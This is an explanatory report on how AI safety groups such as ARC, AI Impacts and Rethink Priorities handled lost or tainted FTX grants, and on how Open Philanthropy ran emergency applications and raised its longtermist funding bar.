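| Counting the promised grant | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10 months |
| Grant lost | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 months |
| Grant lost, $200,000 set aside | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 months |
| Grant lost, spending cut | $400,000 | $60,000 | 6.7 months |
| Grant lost, $200,000 set aside, spending cut | $200,000 | $60,000 | 3.3 months |

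Cutting spending to $60,000 a month restores the group's runway to nearly 7 months, but only if the cut takes effect immediately. If notice periods and leases keep spending at $100,000 a month for two more months, the group uses half its cash before the savings start, and its runway is 5.3 months.

A cut that large would also be hard to make without spending less on staff. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on animal welfare, global health and AI policy, spent about 71% of its $7.7 million on salaries, payroll taxes and benefits in 2022, according to its *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report*. If the invented group had the same proportions, it would spend about $29,000 a month on everything else, and canceling all of that would still leave it spending $71,000 a month.

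An organization's cash balance can also overstate what its director is free to spend, because donors often restrict what their money may pay for. Rethink Priorities ended 2022 with $10.6 million in cash, enough for about 16 months at that year's rate of spending. But donors had earmarked $7.6 million of its net assets for particular work, including $2.7 million for AI and only about $254,000 for surveys. A team can therefore run short of money while the organization as a whole still has cash in reserve.

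AI Impacts, a real group that studies how AI might develop, was about as small as the invented organization. Stewart and Grace (2022) reported on December 22 that it had around $662,000, or 5 to 8 months of runway depending on how frugal it was. That implies spending of $83,000 to $132,000 a month. AI Impacts had expected the Future Fund to pay for its 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the fund's public list shows a $250,000 award for the survey. AI Impacts received none of that money, which would have added two to three months of runway.

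Stewart and Grace were looking for another $395,000 to $895,000 to cover 2023, which implies a budget of roughly $1.1 million to $1.6 million. The lost grant was 16–24% of that.

Some directors had counted FTX's promises at less than face value before November. *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, by Wildeford, Davis and colleagues, describes a crisis exercise the organization ran in August 2022 to plan for losing FTX's money. The organization had no inside information, but chose the scenario because the funding was large and cryptocurrency projects often fail. Its fundraising forecasts already treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than others. If the invented group had counted its $600,000 at half value, it would have planned on 7 months rather than 10. Wildeford and colleagues later thought they should have done more to share their risk assessments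 with other organizations.

### Deciding whether to spend FTX's money

Directors next had to work out how much of their cash had come from FTX. This was not always clear from the donor's name, because some of the money had arrived through other organizations. Rethink Priorities had received contributions from a bankrupt entity both directly and indirectly. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another nonprofit, the New Ventures Fund.

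The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return the full amount. ARC set the money aside because it was unclear how to return it responsibly while the bankruptcy was still developing. It said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back.

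ARC called its decision to promise the return of its full $1.25 million grant particularly straightforward, because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It had to replace the part it had spent with money from other sources. In 2024 ARC returned the grant to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. It gave no figure for its budget, so it is hard to tell how large a sacrifice this was.

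Rethink Priorities also took legal advice, but it did not announce that it would return the money. Its management and board concluded that there was no significant risk of a clawback, and by July 2023 nobody had notified them of one. They therefore did not write down the organization's assets. Auditors consider whether somebody could force an organization to repay, which is a narrower question than the one ARC asked itself.

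By its own account, Lightcone Infrastructure had received around $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse, mostly on its shared offices and online forums, so it could not set the grant aside. It offered the estate a large share of its remaining assets and cash, which was more than the FTX money it had neither spent nor legally committed. The estate rejected the offer and later sued.

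The FTX estate and Lightcone disagreed about what the money had paid for. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*, the estate's filings included a $1 million deposit for a hotel, which the estate described as an unpaid loan. Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, said no FTX money went into buying the venue. The filings also mention a $1.5 million grant that FTX approved for Lightcone in October 2022, weeks before the bankruptcy.

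GiveWell had also passed on its whole grant, directing the $1.5 million to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024. It used unrestricted funds so that the estate would not pursue the charities.

### The argument over keeping the money

The argument for returning the money is that FTX's leaders took it from customers' deposits, so a grantee who keeps it benefits from the theft even without having done anything wrong. *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, a post by someone outside the effective altruism movement, took the strictest position, arguing that grantees should return all of the money to the estate and that keeping it ratified the fraud.

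Other critics thought it was too much to ask grantees to return money they had spent before the bankruptcy, and objected only to their keeping the rest. One compared the unspent money to a stolen car. If a thief gives your car to someone who uses it to deliver food for a food bank, you are still entitled to get it back when the police find it.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, the freelance researcher who gave up the unspent part of her own grants, also argued in *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* that if grantees kept spending the money on causes FTX's leaders cared about, the theft would achieve some of its purpose. Most thieves want the money for themselves, so taking it away is enough to make theft unattractive. She believed that FTX's leaders stole at least partly to fund those causes.

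This argument applies especially to AI safety groups, because AI safety was one of the causes FTX's leaders most wanted to fund. It also rules out moving leftover money to a different safety project. Van Nostrand instead looked for a charity in an area that the FTX Foundation had not valued.

A director also has duties to staff and to projects already underway. Some employees may have left other jobs because of the grant. They are as innocent as FTX's customers, and they would bear much of the loss if their employer gave up money it needed for wages.

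An organization that has already spent its FTX money can repay it only with other people's gifts, which creates a different problem. Someone who gave $10,000 to an alignment group in 2023 presumably wanted to fund alignment research. If the group used that gift to repay FTX's estate, the donor's money would in effect go to FTX's creditors.

The reader of Van Nostrand's post who favored more leniency for individuals than for nonprofits also argued that repayment would leave a charity little worse off than if it had never received the gift, except that it might have funded some slightly weaker work than usual.

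That seems right when the grant paid for work the charity would have done anyway, because the grant freed up the charity's other money. It is less convincing when the charity used the grant to start something new. If it hired three researchers it could not otherwise have afforded, it would have to cut older work that FTX had never supported to repay the grant a year later. ARC similarly thought the moral question was more complex for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not have done without FTX, especially if they had poor fundraising prospects.

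The estate's repayments to customers weaken their claim on grantees but don't remove it. Van Nostrand wrote that customers would receive about 120% of their claims, but those claims were valued at cryptocurrency prices from the date of the bankruptcy. Bitcoin had since risen about sixfold, so a customer who had held bitcoin at FTX would still be much worse off than if FTX had returned the bitcoin.

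On balance, if a group can pay its staff without its unspent FTX money, as ARC could, FTX's customers have the best claim to that money. A group with only a couple of months' runway has good reason to cover wages and notice pay first, then consider giving up what remains. A director could postpone the decision by setting the money aside until the legal position was clearer, but as the invented example shows, this could halve a short runway.

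### Freezing hiring and ranking projects

Rethink Priorities hired 32 people in 2022 and had 58 permanent staff by November. Its longtermism department, which includes its AI policy work, had grown from 3 people to 19. The plans of its general longtermist research, surveys and special projects teams depended partly on FTX funding, either for Rethink Priorities itself or for the organizations it worked with. In late November it paused most further hiring on those three teams. It also postponed some longtermism research jobs it had planned to advertise in December, and expected to open them later in 2023.

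The main exception was a hiring round already in progress for the special projects team, which gives smaller projects administrative support and a legal home. Rethink Priorities (2022) explained that the projects usually pay for this support from their own budgets, so new hires could bring in some of the money needed to cover their cost.

Wildeford and colleagues did not plan to lay anyone off or cut pay. A hiring freeze is easier to accept than either, but it only keeps new hires from shortening the runway. If the invented group with $400,000 hired one more person at a total cost of $10,000 a month, its runway would fall from 4 months to 3.6. A freeze would keep it at 4, which may still be too short.

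Rethink Priorities put existing work ahead of new projects. It wrote that its survival was not threatened, because it had built up financial reserves, but that some of its most promising new projects would have to wait for new funders.

Its fundraising targets show how much more the loss affected growth than survival. Rethink Priorities calculated what it needed to raise by the end of 2022 to start the next year with 18 months of reserves:

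| Growth plan | Longtermism | Whole organization |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $0.7M | $5.3M |
| About 25% growth in 2023 | $1.8M | $8.3M |
| More than doubling over two years | $3.4M | $13.0M |

The longtermism department needed a fifth as much new money to stay at its current size as it did for the fastest expansion. Because the target was 18 months of funding, even a group that fell well short could still pay its staff for some time.

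The teams also had to reconsider what was worth working on. The leader of Rethink Priorities' general longtermism team wrote in a review of the team's year that the crash might have made some research questions especially important. The team had spent much of 2022 on ideas for new longtermist projects and organizations, which make most sense when somebody is likely to fund them. It was rethinking its strategy for 2023, but its leader still thought it plausible that this would remain its main area of research.

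AI Impacts had less scope to cancel the project that lost its grant, since it had already surveyed 738 machine learning experts and paid participants around $30,000. It could still decide what to add in 2023, but options such as another researcher, a second summer internship program, bigger travel and training budgets, and salaries closer to market rates would shorten its runway from 8 months toward 5. It did continue some hiring, growing from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, counting one it was still hiring in late December.

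Some organizations outside AI safety decided to continue their projects even if they lost their grants. ProPublica, which had received only the first of three installments for its reporting on pandemic preparedness and biological threats, told reporters that it would use other resources to continue the work and keep the team, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). It also said that Bankman-Fried's charity was talking to other funders about taking over some of its grants.

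### Asking other funders

Many grantees turned first to Open Philanthropy. On November 10, Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy was already getting a lot of questions. It later invited applications from affected grantees in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, and one reader asked whether to apply if the lost money had mostly been for future runway. Many established groups were probably in that position, with no immediate crisis but with funding that would run out sooner than they had planned.

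AI Impacts had already found other money by December. Jaan Tallinn had just given it $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Open Philanthropy had recently given it $364,893 to cover three months. Together these grants were more than three and a half times as large as the grant it had lost. AI Impacts held $662,000 in December. If that included the whole SFF grant, the organization would otherwise have had only about $116,000, or around a month of spending.

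In an unusual appeal to donors, Stewart and Grace also offered the funder's share of the moral credit for a finished survey to anyone who covered the roughly $30,000 in payments to its participants. They added that the former Future Fund team still deserved credit for encouraging the survey.

In its newsletter for the first quarter of 2023, AI Impacts (2023) said it was still looking for money to continue for the rest of the year. It had moved into an office shared with other organizations, including the safety group FAR AI. Despite the loss of its grant, the survey had by then reached a wide audience through citations on NBC's evening news and in opinion pieces in the New York Times and Bloomberg.

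Rethink Priorities asked mainly for unrestricted donations, which it could move to whichever team needed them. It found fundraising harder in 2023 than in 2022 and thought funding gaps were the main limit on its work. Even so, it launched a new team to study how philanthropists should compare causes, and its AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Groups with several funders

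Public evidence about the main AI safety groups is uneven. The sums below cover only FTX money, and a group may not have received the money it was awarded.

| Organization | FTX money | Share of a year's budget | Other funders | Action and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25M paid | Unknown | Several willing to fill the gap | Set the money aside and returned it in 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities | $700,000 awarded | 9% | Open Philanthropy and others | Paused hiring on three teams, planned no layoffs |
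| AI Impacts | $250,000 awarded, none paid | 16–24% | SFF and Open Philanthropy | Kept hiring, still raising money in early 2023 |
| Lightcone | About $4M paid | Unknown | Unknown | Had spent nearly all of it; the estate sued |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M paid | Unknown | Unknown | The estate sought records |
| Ought | $5M awarded | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apart Research | $95,000 awarded | Unknown | Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF in later years | Still operating in 2025, but short of money |

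The 9% for Rethink Priorities is its award on the Future Fund's list as a share of its 2022 spending, and would be higher if it received other FTX money. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Ought appears to have published an account of how it responded. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new management was considering whether it could recover the center's $6.5 million, but this doesn't show how much the center had left or what it cut.

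In the three best-documented cases, having other funders clearly helped. ARC could give up a large grant because it had other supporters, and AI Impacts got money from two other funders to replace what it had lost. Rethink Priorities could keep its staff because FTX's award was a small part of its income. Markus of the Altruistic Agency and the Cambridge student Korbinian Kettnaker had each planned a year around one grant, and neither could carry out those plans.

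This comparison could mislead for two reasons. Groups that publish a statement about their finances are probably healthier than average, and the ones in the worst trouble may have had nobody left to write one. Groups with several funders also tend to be older and better known, which would have helped them raise money anyway.

Having several funders protects a group only if they do not all run short at the same time. Open Philanthropy supplied a large share of the LTFF's money, so a group funded by both was less diversified than it looked. Even Rethink Priorities, with its much larger budget, wrote that it often relied on a few donors, or on only one for some projects.

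Apart Research ran into this problem later. The Future Fund had awarded it $95,000 in 2022 to start as an organization connecting people with AI safety research. By 2025 it had a wide range of grants and sponsors for specific research projects and events, but its general funding for bringing people into the field still depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. When the LTFF, itself short of money, turned down its application, Apart had to appeal to the public for donations to keep going.

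## Open Philanthropy's emergency applications for stranded grantees

On November 16, 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy opened a special round of applications for Future Fund grantees. It planned to judge their proposals much like any others, at a time when it was raising its standards, and warned that it might reject many. The grants it publicly tied to this round total about $1.1 million. It does not appear to have published the number of applications, the approval rate or the total it paid.

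### Who could apply

Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy posted the call on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which lists it with other offers of help under *FTX-collapse-related resources*. It covered AI risk, biosecurity and work to build the community of people concerned with the long-term future. Open Philanthropy invited grantees to apply if:

- the Future Fund had not paid some or all of their promised grant
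- they had received the money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or customers
- the collapse had disrupted their funding in some other way.

The last condition was deliberately broad. For example, if the Future Fund had promised money to an organization that planned to pass some of it on, the people expecting a share could also apply, even if the Future Fund had never heard of them.

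Open Philanthropy was least sure about grantees who wanted to give money back. It had not decided how to treat their requests and did not know whether they could legally return the money. It encouraged them to apply if in doubt, but told them not to assume that it would fund them or agree with them about the right thing to do.

One reader pointed out that an organization might not want to pay its employees with money that the bankruptcy estate could demand back, or that might turn out to be stolen. A staff member working on the round replied that such an organization should apply. Grantees who had lost only future runway could also apply, although their need was less urgent.

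Staff thought few Future Fund grantees worked on global health or animal welfare. They had contacted the ones they knew of whose work seemed a good fit, and anyone they had missed could use the same form.

### A form that took minutes

Applicants did not have to write a new proposal. According to one applicant, the form said to attach whatever they had originally sent to the Future Fund. It also had two boxes for describing the grant, one for fewer than 20 words and one for fewer than 150, but Open Philanthropy later removed both. The applicant assumed that staff would ask for details later.

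Applicants also had to enter the total that the Future Fund had promised them and how much of it they had not received.

This made sense for people who might soon miss a rent payment or a payroll. It may have worked less well for people funded through regranting, because the regrantor had often made the case for the grant and the grantee might have had little to attach.

### How Open Philanthropy ranked the applications

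Open Philanthropy planned to respond first to applicants who both needed a quick decision and whose work seemed highly likely to clear its new funding bar. For borderline cases, it would try to reply by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the request wasn't urgent. It said borderline cases could take longer while it decided where to set the bar.

The six weeks from November 16 ended on December 28. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive wrote on January 30 that the pause on new grants had ended about a month earlier, once staff had guidance on the new bar for funding. A borderline applicant who was not in a hurry could therefore have waited the full six weeks before anyone at Open Philanthropy knew what standard to apply.

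Open Philanthropy judged these applications by the same standard as in its other longtermist programs, whether the grant was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. Because the collapse had been so sudden, it also promised to consider the benefits of stability and continuity, but it did not say how much weight it would give them.

Even a funder that cares only about cost-effectiveness can have good reason to take over a stranded project. Suppose a study costs $200,000 and is useful only once it is finished, and the Future Fund had paid the first $100,000. A new funder can now get the whole study for $100,000, half the cost of starting an equally valuable one. This is not a reason to fund a project that was weak to begin with, or one that would need support for years.

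Readers had already argued about this in comments on Karnofsky's November 10 post announcing the pause. One commenter, Jakob, wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year and act as an "insurer of last resort." He argued that Open Philanthropy had often said it lacked good projects to fund, and there were now projects already running that people it trusted had vetted. He also worried that some founders would leave or become less ambitious if nobody helped them, and that people thinking of starting something new would notice.

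James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had approved its grants when much more money was available, so passing its checks did not mean a project deserved scarcer money. Jakob had described the help as a bridge to new funders, but Ozden doubted that every project would find a new funder, because technology stocks were down and a recession was likely. He thought the weakest 20% of the Future Fund's projects should close if they were not worth funding. He suggested exit grants of about three months to help people move to other work.

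Jakob agreed that the bar should rise somewhat, and proposed asking the former Future Fund team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those. Open Philanthropy included some grants from FTX-linked funders when it ranked past grants to set its new bar.

Ozden had the better argument about which projects to continue. Because the Future Fund approved regrants by default, its approval was weak evidence that a project was among the best. But Jakob was right that abandoning people abruptly causes harms that a funder misses when comparing projects one at a time. Exit grants reduce some of those harms without continuing every project, and Open Philanthropy ended up paying for something similar.

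### The debate over clawback insurance

People at several AI groups said anonymously that they feared clawbacks, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a DeepLearning.AI article. A reader of the November 16 call for applications asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered promising to cover clawbacks for some grantees. Grantees could then keep working, and Open Philanthropy would pay only if the FTX estate recovered the money. The reader thought this might be cheap and would spare many people stress and excessive caution, but could also make clawbacks more likely.

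A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer anything like this "for various reasons," and later added that it was still working out details and that worried grantees should apply anyway. Open Philanthropy never publicly explained these reasons. Other readers suspected that a guarantee would create legal problems, especially if Open Philanthropy announced it publicly.

Insuring a grantee against clawbacks can cost a funder much less than replacing the grant. In a hypothetical case where a grantee holds $100,000 and the estate has a 10% chance of recovering all of it, a guarantee costs the funder $10,000 on average. Giving the grantee a new $100,000 so that it can return the old money to creditors costs ten times as much.

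But the guarantee could make lawsuits against grantees more likely. One commenter compared the situation to being injured by a careless philosophy student. If the student is uninsured, suing is probably pointless, because the student cannot pay and can declare bankruptcy. If the student has insurance, a lawsuit is much more attractive, and the injured person has less reason to accept a low settlement. Similarly, FTX's lawyers might leave a student with a $30,000 grant alone unless they knew that a foundation with billions of dollars would cover the bill.

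If a guarantee raised the chance of recovery from 10% to 40%, its average cost would rise to $40,000, which is still less than the $100,000 cost of replacement. The commenter's objection therefore shows that insurance could send more of the field's money to the estate than doing nothing would, but not that insurance costs more than replacement. Replacement can also cost less than it seems, because a grantee who has only set the old money aside may get to keep it if the estate never asks for it.

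The estate's later actions suggest that the danger depended on the size of the grant. A guarantee from a rich funder would have made it harder for large recipients to get a discount like GiveWell's. But it would not have made a $10,000 claim much cheaper to litigate, and FTX's lawyers did not think the smallest claims were worth the expense. Open Philanthropy could therefore probably have insured the smallest grants at little cost. The main risk would have been that the estate bundled hundreds of small claims and negotiated with the insurer directly. Nobody knew this in November 2022, when the estate had not yet said what it would do.

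The commenter also separated the legal risk from what they called "moral clawback risk." A grantee who was legally safe might still feel obliged to return the money, or might come to feel that way after learning more about the fraud and how much FTX's customers would get back. Grantees who had already decided to return everything faced a known cost, so they had no risk to insure. The commenter thought full coverage might make undecided grantees too quick to return money, because somebody else would be paying.

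Under the proposal, the insurer would cover legal clawbacks in full but only match what a grantee voluntarily returned out of their own pocket. A grantee who gave up $20,000 would get another $20,000 from the insurer to return. This would discourage people from being generous with someone else's money, but grantees with no savings, whom the clawback risk hurt most, could not have used the match.

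Open Philanthropy instead considered new grants for people who wanted to set their FTX money aside. This avoided creating a guarantee that FTX's lawyers could target, but it cost more per person helped, and grantees had to meet the funding bar to receive a new grant.

### Outside donors

Open Philanthropy also asked other donors for help, but only those who might give more than $250,000, because it could not handle more correspondence. That threshold was ten times the LTFF's median AI safety grant, so it excluded donors who wanted only to replace one student's lost funding.

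Bastian Stern explained in a comment that donors could either add to the money for the emergency round or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them particular kinds of applications, if the applicants agreed. By then Stern was inviting anyone who could give at least $100,000, but he warned that earlier or larger donors might get priority.

Stern noted that adding to the pool would "effectively" mean "funging" Open Philanthropy, or mostly replacing its money with the donor's. Open Philanthropy had no fixed budget for the round and intended to fund whatever cleared its bar. If a donor paid for a $250,000 grant that Open Philanthropy would have made anyway, Open Philanthropy would have $250,000 more for its other work, which may be a good use of the money but would not help an additional FTX grantee.

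Forwarding was therefore better for donors who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about which projects to save. They could support applicants Open Philanthropy had rejected, or pay applicants sooner, but they had to evaluate the applicants themselves, often from old Future Fund proposals. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have reported how many donors used either option or how much they gave.

### One person for technical AI safety

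The technical AI safety applications went to Ajeya Cotra, who had been making grants for at most about six weeks when the call opened. In *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), she wrote that she began in October 2022 and "quickly ended up full-time handling FTXFF bailout grants" (FTXFF is the Future Fund), though in two other places she gave November as her starting month. She returned to more normal work around late January 2023.

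Open Philanthropy was short of experienced people partly because Nick Beckstead had left to run the Future Fund. By 2020 or 2021, its technical AI safety program had a team of three under Beckstead and half of Asya Bergal's time. Beckstead and two colleagues left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved on to other work. When the Future Fund collapsed, the program had one person to deal with the many Future Fund grantees who turned to it.

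Most of Cotra's applicants were professors running research groups, not independent organizations started by members of the effective altruism movement, as she wrote in a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). This is a little surprising, because many of the Future Fund's AI grants went to students and independent researchers. They may have applied to Cotra's colleagues who funded training and career changes, or to the LTFF, or not at all.

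The FTX cases took two months of Cotra's time, during which she could not look for new projects or hire the staff she needed. The staff shortage continued well into 2023.

### The grants that can be traced

Only two public grant records clearly come from the emergency round. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support career transitions for individual Future Fund grantees, a figure it updated in March 2024. It also gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize to data they did not see in training. When it published the Maryland grant, it was still accepting applications and expected it might fund more people.

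Several other grants may have replaced FTX money, but Open Philanthropy did not describe them that way:

| Recipient | Amount | Did Open Philanthropy tie it to the emergency round? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals changing careers | $753,162 | Yes |
| University of Maryland | $350,000 | Yes |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | No |
| AI Impacts | $364,893 | No |
| Cornell University | $342,645 | No |

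The grant to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks most like a replacement for FTX money. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* dates it to November 2022, and the amount exactly matches the FTX grant that ARC decided to return. But the money was for general support over two years and followed an Open Philanthropy grant in March, so Open Philanthropy may have been planning the grant before FTX failed.

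The Cornell grant went to Lionel Levine, a professor whom the Future Fund had also funded, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* and the Future Fund's records. It equaled about 23% of the $1.5 million that the Future Fund had awarded for alignment research at Cornell. How much of that $1.5 million Cornell received is unknown, so Levine's group may have lost a lot of money or very little.

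Open Philanthropy could also help its existing grantees outside the emergency round. On November 10, Karnofsky had promised that Open Philanthropy would honor its own commitments and provide money that core grantees needed to avoid damaging disruptions. An organization like AI Impacts could therefore have received a grant to replace FTX money without applying through the new form.

The career-transition grants probably helped a few dozen people at most. Open Philanthropy did not give the number of recipients, but the Future Fund's six-month grant to David Xu, the independent researcher, was $50,000. At that amount each, the money would have covered 15 people. At $25,000 each, or three months at Xu's rate, it would have covered about 30. The recipients may not all have worked on AI safety, and a career transition could mean a new job in the same field or a move out of it.

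The two grants from the emergency round equal 5–11% of the estimated $10 million to $21 million in unpaid AI safety grants. The whole round came to at least this much, because Open Philanthropy listed many recipients, including organizations, on separate pages. The percentage may still overstate how much of the AI gap these two grants filled, since some of the career money probably went to people working on other causes.

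Open Philanthropy's annual totals are little help in estimating the size of its emergency grants. Cotra estimated that it recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022. A list of grants that Haydn Belfield posted under Karnofsky's January announcement includes $14.5 million for research on deep learning systems in April and $10.7 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in August. Those two amounts alone total $25.2 million, so either the emergency grants were small that year or most of them counted toward 2023.

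In the spring of 2023, a reader of the original call asked how many grants the program had made and how much they were worth, but no one in the thread answered. In May, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) listed the program among the year's highlights, also without numbers.

Without them, we cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy funded most of the applicants it considered or only a few, whether it answered urgent cases in time, or whether continuity ever changed a decision. An approval rate alone would not be enough, because people with plenty of runway could apply and the strongest groups may have found money elsewhere. The most useful figures would be the promised and unpaid Future Fund amounts that applicants entered on the form. Even anonymous totals for the AI applicants could narrow the $10 million to $21 million range considerably.

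## How Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar

Open Philanthropy stopped making most new longtermist grants on November 10, 2022, and resumed about seven weeks later under a much stricter standard. Only about 55% of the money it had granted in the previous 18 months would have met the new bar. The collapse of FTX probably contributed at least as much to the higher bar as the fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets, which had started months earlier.

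### The pause and the reasons for it

Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had no precise definition of its longtermist bar. Karnofsky described the bar as general guidance about which requests staff should fund generously, consider carefully or reject. On the day the Future Fund's team resigned, he announced that Open Philanthropy needed to rethink this guidance. Until it had done so, it would pause most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community.

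Karnofsky gave three reasons for raising the bar. If FTX's foundation stopped paying, its grantees would come to Open Philanthropy, which would then have to fund a smaller percentage of a larger pool. Open Philanthropy also had less money than a year earlier, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. And the longtermist community was growing, so the number of good funding requests would keep growing even without FTX's former grantees.

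Staff could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear any new bar. Applications stayed open, but staff put off evaluating most of them. Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month, and to fund them within three months. He also said that none of the money Open Philanthropy directs was invested in FTX, and that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades.

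### The fall in assets

Open Philanthropy had been getting poorer for most of 2022. Its published statements give the fall since the end of 2021 at four points:

| Date of statement | Available assets compared with the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Down about 40% |
| End of 2022 | Down almost half |
| 2023 | Down about a third |
| March 2024 | Down about 25% |

The July figure comes from *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022). Most of the loss therefore came at least four months before FTX failed. Moskovitz and Tuna had less to give, but they still planned to give away almost everything they had.

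Open Philanthropy responded first in its global health and wellbeing program, which also covers animal welfare and scientific research. It gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million in 2022 instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. It did not announce a similar pause or cut in longtermist grants that summer. According to Berger's review of 2022, longtermist spending had depended mostly on how many good projects staff could find, so a smaller fortune did not immediately limit it.

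### Ranking 18 months of grants

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads but sometimes using his own judgment.

To compare two grants, Open Philanthropy staff asked which one they would fund if they could fund only one. They relied on rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions. They sometimes ranked parts of the same grant separately, because the first $1 million can do far more for a project than the next $1 million.

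The instructions were unclear about whether a large, very good grant should rank above a tiny one with slightly more impact per dollar. Karnofsky at first favored the large grant, but later decided that impact per dollar was the better test and suspected that most rankers had used it anyway.

Staff then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They compared these totals with estimates of how much Open Philanthropy could afford each year. With what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition," they agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 grants only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Staff also had to be careful not to imply that support for tier 5 work would last, since the bar might rise again.

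Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate the value of each grant and compare it with the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. But he had seen several attempts at this, and none had produced recommendations he trusted more than his informal judgment. Ranking is easier because staff only have to decide which of two grants is better, not by how much.

The drawback became clear when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether the marginal grant now had to do two or three times as much good as before. Karnofsky replied that he had no good answer.

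### What passed the new bar

Open Philanthropy had given about 40% of its longtermist dollars from those 18 months to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky offered the midpoint, 55%, as a reasonable single estimate, which amounts to assuming that half the tier 5 money would meet the new bar.

Haydn Belfield, a commenter on the January post, counted 142 longtermist grants over roughly the same period, worth about $235 million. That total may not exactly match the list that staff ranked, but it gives a sense of scale:

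| Tier | Share of past dollars | Approximate amount | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 40% | $94M | Fund |
| 5 | 30% | $70.5M | Fund under certain conditions |
| Below 5 | 30% | $70.5M | Do not fund |

These percentages are shares of dollars, so they do not measure an applicant's chance of getting a grant. The ten largest grants on Belfield's list made up more than half the money. The largest, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, was about 17% of the total. The published percentages could therefore change considerably depending on where staff ranked that grant or its separate parts.

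Another commenter asked whether the higher bar affected individuals and organizations equally, but the January post gave only one set of percentages for all longtermist work. It did not separate AI safety from biosecurity either, so the 55% may be too high or too low for AI safety.

Belfield suggested that a new project would have to be better than the average longtermist grant of the previous 18 months. That is roughly right if "average" means the middle dollar in the ranking. The bar is slightly below the middle dollar, since 55% of the money passed. The bar is higher than that dollar for a project that fell just short of tier 4 and took a long time to investigate.

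A grant could fall below the new bar without having been a mistake. Suppose there are eight projects that cost $1 million each and do 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of good. Two funders with $3 million each can pay for the best six, so the worst project they fund does 3 units. If one funder disappears, the other can pay for only the best three, and its bar rises to 6. If it had previously funded the projects worth 7, 5 and 3, the last two now fall below its bar, even though it is spending as much as before.

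Karnofsky likewise expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funder. But he also expected Open Philanthropy to end support for more projects than usual, though it tried to give organizations time to plan. The grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, for example, would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy later asked the venue's owner to sell it.

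### How much to spend each year

Open Philanthropy also had to decide how quickly to use up its money. Karnofsky's team estimated how much it could spend on longtermist work each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years.

Suppose a funder starts with capital *K*, earns a real return *r* (the return after inflation) and spends the same amount *s* at the end of each year. After one year it has *K*(1 + *r*) − *s*. After *n* years it has:

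*K*(1 + *r*)^*n* − *s*[(1 + *r*)^*n* − 1]/*r*

Setting this to zero, so that the money runs out in year *n*, gives the share of the initial capital that the funder can spend each year:

*s*/*K* = *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Karnofsky used a return of 5%. Over 20 years, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, so the share is 0.05/0.623, or 8.0%. Over 50 years it is 0.05/0.913, or 5.5%. The table adds two shorter horizons and the case in which the money never runs out:

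| Years until the money runs out | Share of initial capital spent each year | Yearly spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $231M |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130M |
| 20 | 8.0% | $80M |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55M |
| Never | 5.0% | $50M |

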